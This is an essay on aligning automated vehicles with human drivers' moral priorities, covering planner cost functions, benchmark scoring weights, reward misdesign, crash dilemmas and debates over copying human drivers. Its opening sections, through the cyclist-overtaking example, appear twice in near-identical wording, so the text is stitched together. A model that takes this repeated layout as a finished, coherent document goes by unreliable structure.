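# Aligning automated vehicles with the moral priorities of human drivers

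## What it means to align a car with a driver's priorities

An automated vehicle (AV) does all the driving itself, without a human monitoring it, at least within set conditions. Such cars already carry paying passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has driven more than 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what its engineers learned.

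An automated vehicle (AV) has to leave some amount of room for pedestrians, wait some length of time behind bicycles and accept some gaps in traffic but not others. Human drivers make these choices by habit as they drive, whereas an AV's developers make them in advance, in software. This task is an example of value alignment, which means getting a machine to behave in a way that represents human goals, either by explicit programming or, as Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* puts it, implicitly through learning. One proposal is to model AVs on a trustworthy human driver. Judging it requires knowing where the software can represent a priority and what "a driver's priorities" refers to.

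### How a planner chooses a path

The planner is the part of the driving software that compares possible paths and speeds and picks one. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner whose code is public. As the car moves, the planner repeatedly generates many candidate paths from the car's current state and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user nearby. It then sorts the paths into classes, so that a path above a maximum acceptable risk is considered only when nothing better exists. Finally, it scores the paths in the best available class, and the car follows the one with the lowest score.

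The scoring formula is the cost function, and its weights settle what the planner trades for what. In ordinary driving, Geisslinger and colleagues add up three costs:

total cost = risk + mobility + comfort

Mobility means reaching the destination quickly, and comfort means gentle acceleration. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1. The harm estimate depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle struck, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. It deliberately leaves out age and gender. If no acceptable path remains, the formula drops mobility and comfort and uses only risk.

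Nobody needs to intend a moral position for such a formula to contain one. *NAVSIM* (2024), a public benchmark for driving software, scores a planned path over four seconds of recorded traffic like this:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × safety margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Hitting another road user or leaving the drivable area reduces the score to zero, though the benchmark ignores some collisions that it does not count as the car's fault, such as those that happen while the car is standing still. The safety-margin term is all or nothing, and it falls to 0 if the car, projected forward at constant speed and heading, comes too close in time to a collision. A smooth path that makes full progress but breaches the margin scores 7/12, as does one that keeps the margin but makes no progress. The benchmark therefore penalizes a near miss as much as four seconds of lost progress.

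The benchmark's designers took these weights from an earlier planner and competition. They report that equal weights would have left the top three entries in their 2024 contest in the same order. This is reassuring for ranking competitors but shows little about a single manoeuvre, where the weights can determine whether a tight gap is worth taking. *ReactDrive* (2026) still uses weights of 5, 5 and 2.

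Weights can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Many driving systems learn by trial and error from a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) used nine published reward functions to score two drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the drive with the crash the higher score. These were research prototypes (one of them for a racing game), and no company put them on the road. Their designers presumably did not prefer a crash to staying parked, but they had picked numbers that made the software learn.

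Leaving a consideration out of a car's design has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues give the example of passenger comfort. If the reward omits it, the car may learn to lurch. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* reports a more alarming case from road tests of an experimental AV. The perception software detected a cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the planner to take in information about cyclists, so it chose paths that would have hit the cyclist. A backup system braked in time.

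Outsiders have a harder time finding out how the newest commercial systems weigh competing priorities. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, and a separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and the law. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the size of any reward. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers but now has far more miles from its own cars, so the human priorities in its software depend more and more on what its engineers choose to reward. Some competitors use one "end-to-end" network that runs from sensors to steering. A Waymo vice president, who has an obvious interest in doing so, criticises this approach in Axios' *Waymo says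 there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may hold no explicit trade-off between a cyclist's safety and a passenger's time, so anyone who wants to know the trade-off has to infer it from how the car drives.

### Crash dilemmas and everyday risk

Public discussion of the ethics of automated vehicles usually starts from the crash dilemma, a situation in which some harm is unavoidable and the choice is who bears it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives a typical version in which a child runs into the road at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Such cases are modelled on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one.

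Goodall thinks these cases are useful for stress-testing a rule. If a car that always minimised total harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would aim for the one wearing a helmet, which most people would find unfair. But he objects that the cases leave out most of driving. They offer two options with certain results, whereas a real car has many options and must rely on probabilities. For example, it might detect a pedestrian with only 90% confidence.

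Risk distribution, the broader notion, is the way a manoeuvre divides the chance and severity of harm among occupants and other road users, even when no crash follows. On a road with two 3.5-metre lanes, for example, a cyclist might take up the outer 0.8 metres of one lane while an AV two metres wide comes up behind and another car of the same width approaches in the middle of the opposite lane. If the AV passes the cyclist with half a metre to spare, it clears the oncoming car by 95 centimetres. If it leaves the cyclist a full metre, 45 centimetres remain between the cars. At a metre and a half, the two cars collide. Giving the cyclist more room therefore shifts risk onto the AV's passengers and the people in the oncoming car. The AV can also wait, which delays its passengers and leaves the cyclist with a car close behind.

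Some invented figures show what the weights do here. The risks are in arbitrary units.

| Option | Cyclist | Oncoming car | AV's passengers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at half a metre | 8 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Pass at one metre | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Wait behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 seconds |

If the planner weights everyone's risk equally and counts each second of delay as one unit, the half-metre pass and waiting each total 10. The one-metre pass totals 9, so the car chooses it. If the weight on delay is halved, waiting has the lowest total, at 6. If delay keeps its original weight but only the passengers' risk counts, the half-metre pass has the lowest total, at 1, against 3 for the one-metre pass and 9 for waiting. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds this choice of whose risk to count into its planner, calling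 the setting that counts only the car's own risk "selfish" and the one that counts everybody's "ethical". In simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, moving from selfish to ethical weights shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the automated vehicle.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, analyzed a simpler case of passing a cyclist, with no oncoming traffic but road markings that forbid overtaking. They scored four paths for a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes being followed for long. With equal weights for all three people, the overtake with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst. Other weights changed which path scored best. I would be wary of using the equal-weights result to decide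 how cars should pass cyclists, since it depends on how fast each person's satisfaction decays in the formulas, but it shows that treating everyone equally can still produce a close pass.

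## What it means to align a car with a driver's priorities

An automated vehicle (AV) performs the whole driving task itself, without a human monitoring it, at least within set conditions. Such cars already carry passengers. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has covered more than 200 million miles with no human driving, and its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what its engineers learned.

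An automated vehicle (AV) must be able to determine how much room to leave pedestrians, how long to wait behind bicycles, and which gaps in traffic to accept. Human drivers settle these things by habit as they drive, while an AV's developers settle them in advance, in software. This task is called value alignment, which means getting a machine to behave in a way that represents human goals. It can be done by explicit programming or, as Monash Lens' *The case for coding automated vehicles with human values* explains, implicitly through learning. One proposal for cars is to use a trustworthy human driver as the model. Judging this proposal requires knowing where in the software priorities can be encoded and what "a driver's priorities" refers to.

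### How a planner chooses a path

The planner is the part of the driving software that chooses among possible paths and speeds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner with publicly available code. As the car moves, the planner repeatedly generates many candidate paths from the car's current state and estimates the risk each path poses to every nearby road user. It then sorts the paths into classes, so that a path above a maximum acceptable risk is considered only when no better path exists. It scores the paths in the best available class, and the car follows the one with the lowest score.

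The scoring formula is the cost function, and its weights settle what the planner trades for what. In ordinary driving, Geisslinger and colleagues add up three costs:

total cost = risk + mobility + comfort

Mobility means reaching the destination quickly, and comfort means gentle acceleration. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1. The harm estimate depends on the speeds and masses of the two parties and on the angle and point of impact, with separate curves for people inside vehicles and people on foot or on bicycles. It deliberately leaves out age and gender. If no acceptable path remains, the formula includes only risk.

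Nobody needs to intend a moral position for such a formula to contain one. *NAVSIM* (2024), a public benchmark for driving software, scores a planned path over four seconds of recorded traffic like this:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × safety margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

Hitting another road user or leaving the drivable area brings the score to zero, though the benchmark ignores some collisions it does not consider the car's fault, such as when the car is standing still. The safety-margin term is all or nothing, and falls to 0 if the car, projected forward at constant speed and heading, comes too close in time to a collision. A smooth path that makes full progress but breaches the margin therefore scores 7/12, the same as a car that keeps the margin but makes no progress for four seconds.

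The benchmark's designers took these weights from an earlier planner and competition. They report that equal weights would have left the top three entries in their 2024 contest in the same order. That is reassuring for ranking competitors, but it is little guide to a single manoeuvre, where the weights can determine whether a tight gap is worth taking. *ReactDrive* (2026) still uses weights of 5, 5 and 2.

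Weights can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Many driving systems learn by trial and error from a reward, which is a cost with its sign reversed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used nine published reward functions to score two drives, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. These were research designs, one of them for a racing game, and their designers presumably did not intend this ranking. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by hand until the software learned to drive to their satisfaction.

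Leaving a priority out of the reward has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. If the reward omits passenger comfort, the car may learn to lurch. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes a more alarming case from road tests. An experimental AV's perception software detected a cyclist, but the engineers had not set up the planner to use information about cyclists. The planner chose paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system braked in time.

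Outsiders have a harder time finding the weights in commercial systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking, and a separate layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and the law. Neither of Waymo's posts gives the size of a single reward. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers but now has far more miles from its own cars, so the human priorities in its software probably depend increasingly on what its engineers choose to reward. Some competitors rely on one "end-to-end" network that runs from sensors to steering. A Waymo vice president, who has an obvious interest in doing so, criticises this approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI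 shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Such a network may hold no explicit trade-off between a cyclist's safety and a passenger's time, so anyone who wants to know the trade-off has to infer it from how the car drives.

### Crash dilemmas and everyday risk

Public discussion of AV ethics often starts with the crash dilemma, in which some harm is unavoidable and the choice is who bears it. In a typical version from *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016), a child runs into the road at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Such cases are modelled on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one.

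Goodall thinks crash dilemmas are useful for testing a rule. For example, if a car that always minimised total harm had to hit one of two motorcyclists, it would aim for the one wearing a helmet, and many people would find that unfair. But he objects that the dilemmas leave out most of driving. They offer two options with certain results, whereas a real car has many options whose results are only probable.

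Risk distribution is the broader notion. It refers to how a manoeuvre divides the chance and severity of harm among occupants and other road users, even when no crash follows. For example, suppose a road has two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide. A cyclist takes up the outer 0.8 metres of one lane, an AV two metres wide comes up behind, and another car of the same width approaches in the middle of the opposite lane. If the AV passes half a metre from the cyclist, it clears the oncoming car by 95 centimetres. If it leaves the cyclist a full metre, only 45 centimetres remain between the cars. At a metre and a half, the two cars collide. Giving the cyclist more room narrows the gap between the cars by the same amount, which shifts risk onto the AV's passengers and the people in the oncoming car. The AV can also wait, but this delays its passengers and leaves the cyclist with a car close behind.

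Some invented figures show what the weights do here. The risks are in arbitrary units.

| Option | Cyclist | Oncoming car | AV's passengers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at half a metre | 8 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Pass at one metre | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Wait behind | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 seconds |

Suppose the planner counts everyone's risk equally and adds one unit for each second of delay. Passing at one metre totals 9, while passing at half a metre and waiting each total 10, so the car passes at one metre. If the weight on delay is halved, the total for waiting falls to 6 and the car waits. If delay keeps its original weight but only the passengers' risk counts, the totals are 1 for the half-metre pass, 3 for the one-metre pass and 9 for waiting, so the car passes at half a metre. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) builds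 this choice of whose risk to count into a planner, with a "selfish" setting that counts only the car's own risk and an "ethical" one that counts everybody's. In simulations by Geisslinger and colleagues, ethical weights shifted risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the AV.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) considered a simpler case of overtaking a cyclist, with no oncoming traffic but with road markings that forbid overtaking. They scored four paths by how well each satisfied a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants space and dislikes having a car behind for long. With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored best and staying behind scored worst. Other weights changed which path scored best. Treating everyone equally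 can therefore still produce a close pass, though the result depends on how fast each person's satisfaction decays in the formulas and doesn't settle how cars should pass cyclists.

Even a car's position in its lane distributes risk among road users. Goodall discusses a patent in which an AV between a large truck and a small car moves away from the truck, presumably because a crash with the small car would be less severe. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone having asked them. One person who keeps to the right side of the lane affects few others, but the same behavior programmed into a whole fleet changes the crash statistics.

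### Four meanings of "the driver's priorities"

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of a value as an abstract concept, such as safety or fairness, that guides behaviour and takes its meaning from the context. A preference ranks one option above another, such as waiting above squeezing past. The paper models a person's value system as a set of weights on values, which is convenient because a cost function has the same form. The difficulty is deciding where the weights should come from.

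A driver's priorities could come from stated preferences, which are what people say should be done or say they would do. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans where an AV should drive between two other road users. In the preprint, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that 1,807 people each positioned the car on a screen, knowing that the middle gave the lowest chance of a crash and that any crash would kill everyone involved. On average they moved it away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined themselves as the AV's passenger. They accepted extra danger for the sake of strangers, though only in a hypothetical scenario that put them at no real risk.

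Revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what drivers do, can look different from stated ones. *Driver Behavior When Overtaking Cyclists Riding in Different Group Configurations* reviews measurements from a bicycle fitted with sensors, which showed that an oncoming vehicle influenced the pass more than anything else and reduced the margin that drivers kept while passing. The smaller margin could mean that drivers put their own safety ahead of the cyclist's, or equally that they misjudged the gap. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point to the general problem that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some engineers treat behaviour as the norm anyway. Under the newer NAVSIM scoring that *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes, the software is not penalised for breaking a rule where the recorded human driver broke it too.

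People also have views about how others should drive, and these can be stricter than what they want for themselves. Krügel and Uhl cite a 2016 finding by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that people approved of AVs that minimise total harm and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to own one that protects its passengers at all costs. What people approve of matters especially for AVs, because an AV is somebody else's car to everyone outside it.

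The remaining candidate is what drivers would endorse on reflection, given the facts and time to think. A driver who squeezed past a cyclist may watch the recording and say that he should have waited. Goodall notes that software replaces a driver's instinct with decisions that programmers may have made years before the crash. This is a reason to prefer the reflective standard, since programmers have time to think that the driver lacked. However, there is little evidence on what reflection changes. In the German survey, people who solved a puzzle that quick thinkers often get wrong gave more weight to the number of passengers, but only when the AV was empty. Researchers also can't observe a fully considered judgement directly, so they may substitute their own when they try to reconstruct one.

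### Three kinds of moral reasoning

Utilitarian reasoning judges an act by its results and favours the option with the least total harm or the most total benefit. For a car behind a cyclist, this means adding up everyone's risk and the delay. Deontological reasoning judges an act by duties and rules that hold even when breaking them would produce a better result, such as never crossing a solid line or never passing a cyclist too closely. Virtue-based reasoning judges an act by whether a patient and considerate driver would do it. The idea of copying a trustworthy driver is closest to this last approach, although the software that implements it usually adds up numerical penalties.

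Harm reduction, strict rules and virtue ethics are each hard to apply to driving. The helmeted motorcyclist is a problem for pure harm reduction. Strict rules have a different problem, which Goodall illustrates with a proposed system that puts avoiding pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. He objects that it might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another car when braking would have led to only a mild bump. Virtue ethics gives little numerical guidance, such as how much distance a patient driver should leave. Working planners mix the approaches. In the NAVSIM formula, the terms that can reduce the score to zero act like rules, and the weighted average is a utilitarian trade-off.

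### The research questions

- Whose priorities should count? An AV has no driver, and Knox and colleagues list passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among those with a stake. British law's "careful and competent" driver answers only part of this. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their weights to a social consensus that does not yet exist.
- How can researchers measure them? Surveys record what people say, and traffic recordings what they do. Approval and reflective judgement need other methods, and the results may conflict.
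- How should engineers encode the answer? They can write it as weights, as hard limits or as rewards for a system that learns, or they can train the software to imitate chosen drivers.
- How can anyone check the result? Knox and colleagues found no established way, as of 2021, to measure how well a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects. Their own test, which compares two drives that people rank the same way, catches a formula that prefers crashing to parking. It cannot settle the pass with the oncoming car, where people may disagree about the right answer.

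## Whether human drivers are the right moral model

Measuring drivers' moral priorities is useful only if those priorities can help engineers decide how an AV ought to drive. Researchers have given three main reasons to think they can: moral judgement depends on context, the public has to accept AVs, and other road users have to be able to predict what AVs will do.

### The argument from context

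Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, argue in roughly these steps:

1. Moral judgement depends heavily on context, and nothing in people's ethical intuitions holds true regardless of it.
2. Psychologists don't yet understand moral judgement well enough to build a general model that would cover every context.
3. A car's ethical decisions should agree with the decisions people make.
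4. Designers should therefore base a car's decisions in a given context on human decisions made in the same context.

Sütfeld and colleagues draw their evidence for the role of context from variants of the trolley problem. Most people say they would pull a lever to divert a tram from five people towards one, but only a minority say they would push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. The way a dilemma is presented also affects people's choices. In an experiment they cite, around 10% of people who read the footbridge case chose to push, against up to 70% of those who faced it in virtual reality. Sütfeld and colleagues therefore put their volunteers at the wheel of a virtual car and gave them either one or four seconds to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

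"Context" can mean the situation being judged, such as pulling a lever or pushing someone, or the state of the person judging, who may be reading calmly or driving at speed. There is reason to prefer decisions made at the wheel to questionnaire answers only if hurried drivers choose differently from calm readers, and the evidence that they do is mixed. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, compared six ways of presenting traffic dilemmas and found that the method had little effect on people's choices. The review *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* lists larger effects for the classic trolley case, including a study in which 95% of choices were utilitarian in virtual reality, compared with 76% in text.

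The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) and Sütfeld and colleagues draw very different conclusions from context-dependence. The Commission held that a choice between one human life and another depends on "the actual specific situation" (quoted in Futurism's *Germany Drafts World’s First Ethical Guidelines for Self-Driving Cars*), and inferred that nobody can clearly standardise such choices. Sütfeld and colleagues infer that designers should collect more data. They differ because Sütfeld and colleagues also assume that cars should agree with people, a criterion they state but do not defend.

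### Keeling's two objections

The philosopher Geoff Keeling replied in a commentary under the same title. Keeling (2017) first objects to how Sütfeld and colleagues infer (B), that "There is no ground truth in our ethical intuitions which holds irrespective of context," from (A), that people's intuitions about when it is permissible to inflict harm differ with context. He finds (B) unclear and charitably reads it as particularism, which denies the generalist view that a set of principles determines the right act in every situation. Since (A) is a finding about psychology and (B) is a claim about the nature of morality, Sütfeld and colleagues need to explain why (A) supports (B).

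The fact that people's decisions change with context doesn't show that they lack a principle, because a fixed principle can lead to different decisions in different contexts. For example, a planner that always keeps expected harm below the same limit will leave a cyclist more room at 80 km/h than at 30 km/h.

Keeling's other objection grants particularism. He argues that Sütfeld and colleagues either believe that human snap judgements in comparable collisions determine the right thing for an AV to do, or have inferred how AVs ought to allocate harm from how humans do allocate it. He rejects the second as an invalid step from "is" to "ought". The first needs an explanation, and he doubts that a good one exists. A driver in a collision cannot think critically, but the people who design the software can, so it is reasonable to expect better judgement from them. He would start from one of the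 best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (which asks what principles people could justify to one another). A car that refines its ethics by learning would still need a starting point, and Keeling thinks a carefully developed theory is a better one than snap judgements.

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, deny that they depend on particularism. They matched the context to find out what people's intuitions in that context are, which doesn't commit them to a view on whether general principles exist. The reply works, but it turns a claim about what cars should do into one about how to run experiments. Their original paper applied the conclusion to "any implementation" of ethical decision-making.

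On snap judgements, Sütfeld and colleagues answer that volunteers given four seconds agreed with one another to a surprising degree, and that one second produced a similar pattern. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which found significantly less consistent choices at one second and concluded that people are "ill-equipped to make moral decisions quickly". The paper also noted that real drivers typically have much less than a second to decide. Strictly matching the conditions of real driving would therefore favour the hurried decisions that Sütfeld and colleagues trust least.

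Sütfeld and colleagues are more convincing on the shortcomings of moral theories. Philosophers don't agree on which theory is right, and the theories rarely include numbers. Suppose a car must either kill a dog almost certainly or take a 5% risk of injuring a person. "Minimise harm" can't be applied until somebody has put a value on the dog's life and on the injury. Sütfeld and colleagues think that observing people can provide starting values and help designers choose between conflicting theories. They think it can also reveal neglected considerations, such as the value of animals, and show where a theory offends common intuition. Designers could then change the values or remove factors to satisfy the law or a moral theory. This version of the proposal treats human decisions as evidence that designers may overrule, but leaves open why that evidence deserves any weight.

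### Getting from "is" to "ought"

An argument from drivers' behaviour to an AV's needs a moral premise in the middle:

- Drivers in these conditions leave a cyclist one metre.
- An AV ought to do what drivers do in the same conditions.
- So the AV ought to leave a cyclist one metre.

Traffic recordings can establish the first line but provide no evidence for the second, which there are also reasons to doubt. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes the worry that people are biased, ignorant, weak-willed or selfish, so data on their behaviour are "morally sub-optimal" at best.

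Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, accept that no "ought" follows from an "is". They follow the neuro-ethicist Joshua Greene, who holds that scientific results can still contribute to a moral argument if somebody supplies the moral premise. They use the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise either until the two agree.

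Bergmann and colleagues' volunteers took age into account when they chose whom to hit while driving a virtual car. But Christoph Lütge, a member of the German commission, says in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a car should not decide by age, physical condition or sex, because human dignity is inviolable. Reflective equilibrium does not automatically favour either the volunteers' judgements or the commission's principle. People may give up their preference for sparing the young once they consider what it means to rank lives in software, or they may keep it, in which case the rule needs a better defence. A choice made in four seconds cannot show which would happen, because the method depends on the judgements people keep after they have heard the principle.

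Another defense of copying drivers draws on a distinction in Keeling's (2019) *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* between a criterion of rightness, which explains what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method of choosing. A utilitarian may believe that only good results make an act right and still advise people to cultivate gratitude and kindness instead of calculating, since this may produce better results. Similarly, copying good drivers might be a sound procedure even if nothing about drivers makes an act right. Experienced drivers know a good deal that engineers would struggle to write down, such as how cyclists wobble and pedestrians hesitate. Once designers have chosen a criterion, they can test whether copying drivers meets it better than a formula does.

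### Acceptance and predictability

Public acceptance could be another reason to model AVs on human drivers. Bergmann and colleagues argue that AVs could prevent many of the world's 1.3 million annual road deaths, but perhaps only if the cars behave in ways people accept. They also report that the choices people made in simulated dilemmas correlated strongly with what observers found acceptable. If so, the public would probably accept a car that makes the same choices.

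People may want automated vehicles (AVs) to behave differently from human drivers. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) cites research in which participants expected AVs, unlike human drivers, to act in a utilitarian way in all circumstances. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* also found that people evaluate the actions of human drivers and AVs differently in road-accident dilemmas. The most acceptable AV may therefore not be the one that acts most like a human driver, and manufacturers who care about acceptance would learn more by asking people how AVs should behave than by observing how people drive.

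Public acceptance is also weak evidence that an AV's moral principles are right. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that AV ethics calls for a social compromise because people disagree about moral principles. Keeling (2019) agrees that an answer needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough, since a society could settle on immoral principles. In *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues add that people may accept a technology because they lack information or realistic alternatives. Waymo's passengers, for example, cannot look up what its software is rewarded for, and cyclists riding near its cars have not agreed to anything.

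The argument from predictability is stronger, at least for everyday traffic, because it does not require drivers to be morally right. One expectation that experts voiced in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) is that an AV should behave towards other road users like a predictable "good driver". A car that waits for a far larger gap than anyone expects may surprise the driver behind it. Sütfeld and colleagues similarly argue that excessive caution might tempt other drivers into risky overtaking.

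However, this supports copying only the habits that others can see and rely on, including bad ones. If everyone in a city rolls through stop signs, a car that stops is unpredictable. A thing can also be predictable without resembling a human. Van Lier and colleagues observe that people live safely with animals, which don't share human values, by learning what the animals can and can't do. They also warn that form creates expectations, so a humanoid robot that can stand up in ways no human can may surprise people. An AV that looks like an ordinary car presumably leads people to expect ordinary driving, which is a reason either to drive that way or to make the difference visible.

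### One driver's second and a fleet's policy

People rarely blame a driver who chooses badly in a fraction of a second with incomplete knowledge. A manufacturer decides in advance, so it doesn't have that excuse. Sütfeld and colleagues say this themselves. Excusing a driver's choice gives no one else a reason to copy it. A company that programmed a car to swerve into the wrong lane would be to blame, even though a driver who did the same in panic may not be.

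Automated fleets also differ from individual drivers in scale. Suppose a certain conflict arises once in 10 million miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 5% chance of encountering it. A fleet that covers 200 million miles would encounter it about 20 times on average.

A fleet also removes the variety among human drivers. If seven in ten drivers overtake cyclists at a given spot and the rest wait, a fleet that copies the majority overtakes every time. It matches the typical driver, but it overtakes cyclists there more often than human drivers did. The fleet could instead match the traffic as a whole by overtaking at random 70% of the time, but no individual driver decides that way, and a random choice would be odd to defend to an injured cyclist.

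The best reply is to match drivers' reflective judgements, which removes the panic and gives drivers some of the designer's advantages. But this gives up much of the argument from context, because drivers are not at the wheel when they reflect. It also raises the question of why drivers should do the reflecting rather than designers. Keeling's answer assumes that designers will use their time for moral thought, but the hand-tuned rewards in Knox and colleagues' study give little reason to expect this. Designers' employers also have an interest in quick and comfortable rides. Asking drivers, and preferably cyclists and pedestrians too, is a check on designers.

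### Preferences, values and the role of a driver

Drivers' choices may also be the wrong thing to copy because they don't show the drivers' reasons. According to *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a preference captures only the end result of moral reasoning. Suppose three drivers wait behind a cyclist. One is obeying the solid line, one is afraid of scratching his paint, and one thinks the cyclist has as much right to the road as she does. Recordings of all three would show the same preference. But the first would overtake if the line were broken, and the second would squeeze past if he were in a fully insured rental car. Software that had learned only from the recordings could not anticipate either change.

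The same paper argues that nobody can distinguish moral progress from arbitrary change without knowing the reasons behind the change. For example, drivers who leave cyclists more room than they did ten years ago may have come to respect them, or may just want to avoid the cost of replacing a wing mirror.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also objects that some values may be incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale, but a cost function puts risk and delay on one scale. Someone who refuses to say how many seconds of delay a broken leg is worth isn't necessarily confused, though the car still has to pass or wait. Hard limits on risk accommodate such a person better than weights do, but someone still has to choose a number for each limit.

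Defenders of preferences can answer that a preference may include concern for others or for norms, which *Full-Stack Alignment* concedes is technically possible. They can also point out that a value such as respect doesn't specify how many centimetres of clearance a planner should leave. In practice, researchers may need to use choices to set such numbers and reasons to identify where they stop applying.

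*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that each AI system should be aligned with standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. Driving is such a role, and people already apply its standards when they complain about one another's driving. This is the best support for the proposal that automated vehicles should match trustworthy drivers. The car would copy what drivers do when they live up to the role, rather than what they do on average. The proposal also avoids much of the objection to deriving an "ought" from an "is", because it starts from a moral term, "trustworthy".

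Modelling automated vehicles on good drivers requires somebody to decide which drivers qualify. Researchers who select drivers by their crash records make avoiding harm the standard, while those who ask cyclists give cyclists a say in what counts as good driving. If anyone could state the standard completely, the drivers would be unnecessary, so the approach is useful to the extent that people can recognise good driving more reliably than they can state it as a formula.

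### Cars with no ethics of their own

In *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), Evans, de Moura and colleagues reject any attempt to reproduce a driver's moral reasoning. They argue that software cannot deliberate about dignity or fairness because it manipulates numbers without knowing what they stand for.

Despite its title, the paper argues that engineers must take ethics into account. It gives the example of a coffee machine that decides whom to serve and ends up serving young men but never old women. The machine has no opinion about women, but people would reasonably call the result discrimination, and its designers have to prevent it. For cars, the paper proposes that decisions match the moral expectations of the people affected. Every road user has a claim to safety, and the claim is stronger for someone a crash would injure more. Designers add a "valence", an extra weight that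 reflects what society finds acceptable, and a "profile", a rule for settling conflicts. One profile favours the person with the highest valence as long as the car's passenger faces no severe risk.

This barely weakens the case for matching, since a car can wait behind a cyclist without being patient. A bigger change is that the public's expectations replace the driver's behaviour as the model, which brings back the problems with acceptance. Evans and colleagues insist that valences must not become a popularity ranking and should reflect factors such as vulnerability and liability. But they also name age groups and genders as possible criteria, which Lütge rules out.

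They are less persuasive about ordinary driving, where they say a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once. When a car passes between a cyclist and an oncoming car, those claims conflict. Their own formulas seem to allow for such conflicts, because the weights apply "in all driving situations, normal or in a collision".

### Tolerated misalignment

Van Lier and colleagues write about robots that keep learning new skills after release, and mention self-driving cars only in passing. They argue that complete alignment with human values is impossible because nobody has undisputed authority to choose the values, a short list is vague while a long one contains conflicts, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to encode them with all their exceptions. All four problems apply to AVs, although a manufacturer can test a fixed version of its software more thoroughly than anyone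 can test a robot that keeps learning.

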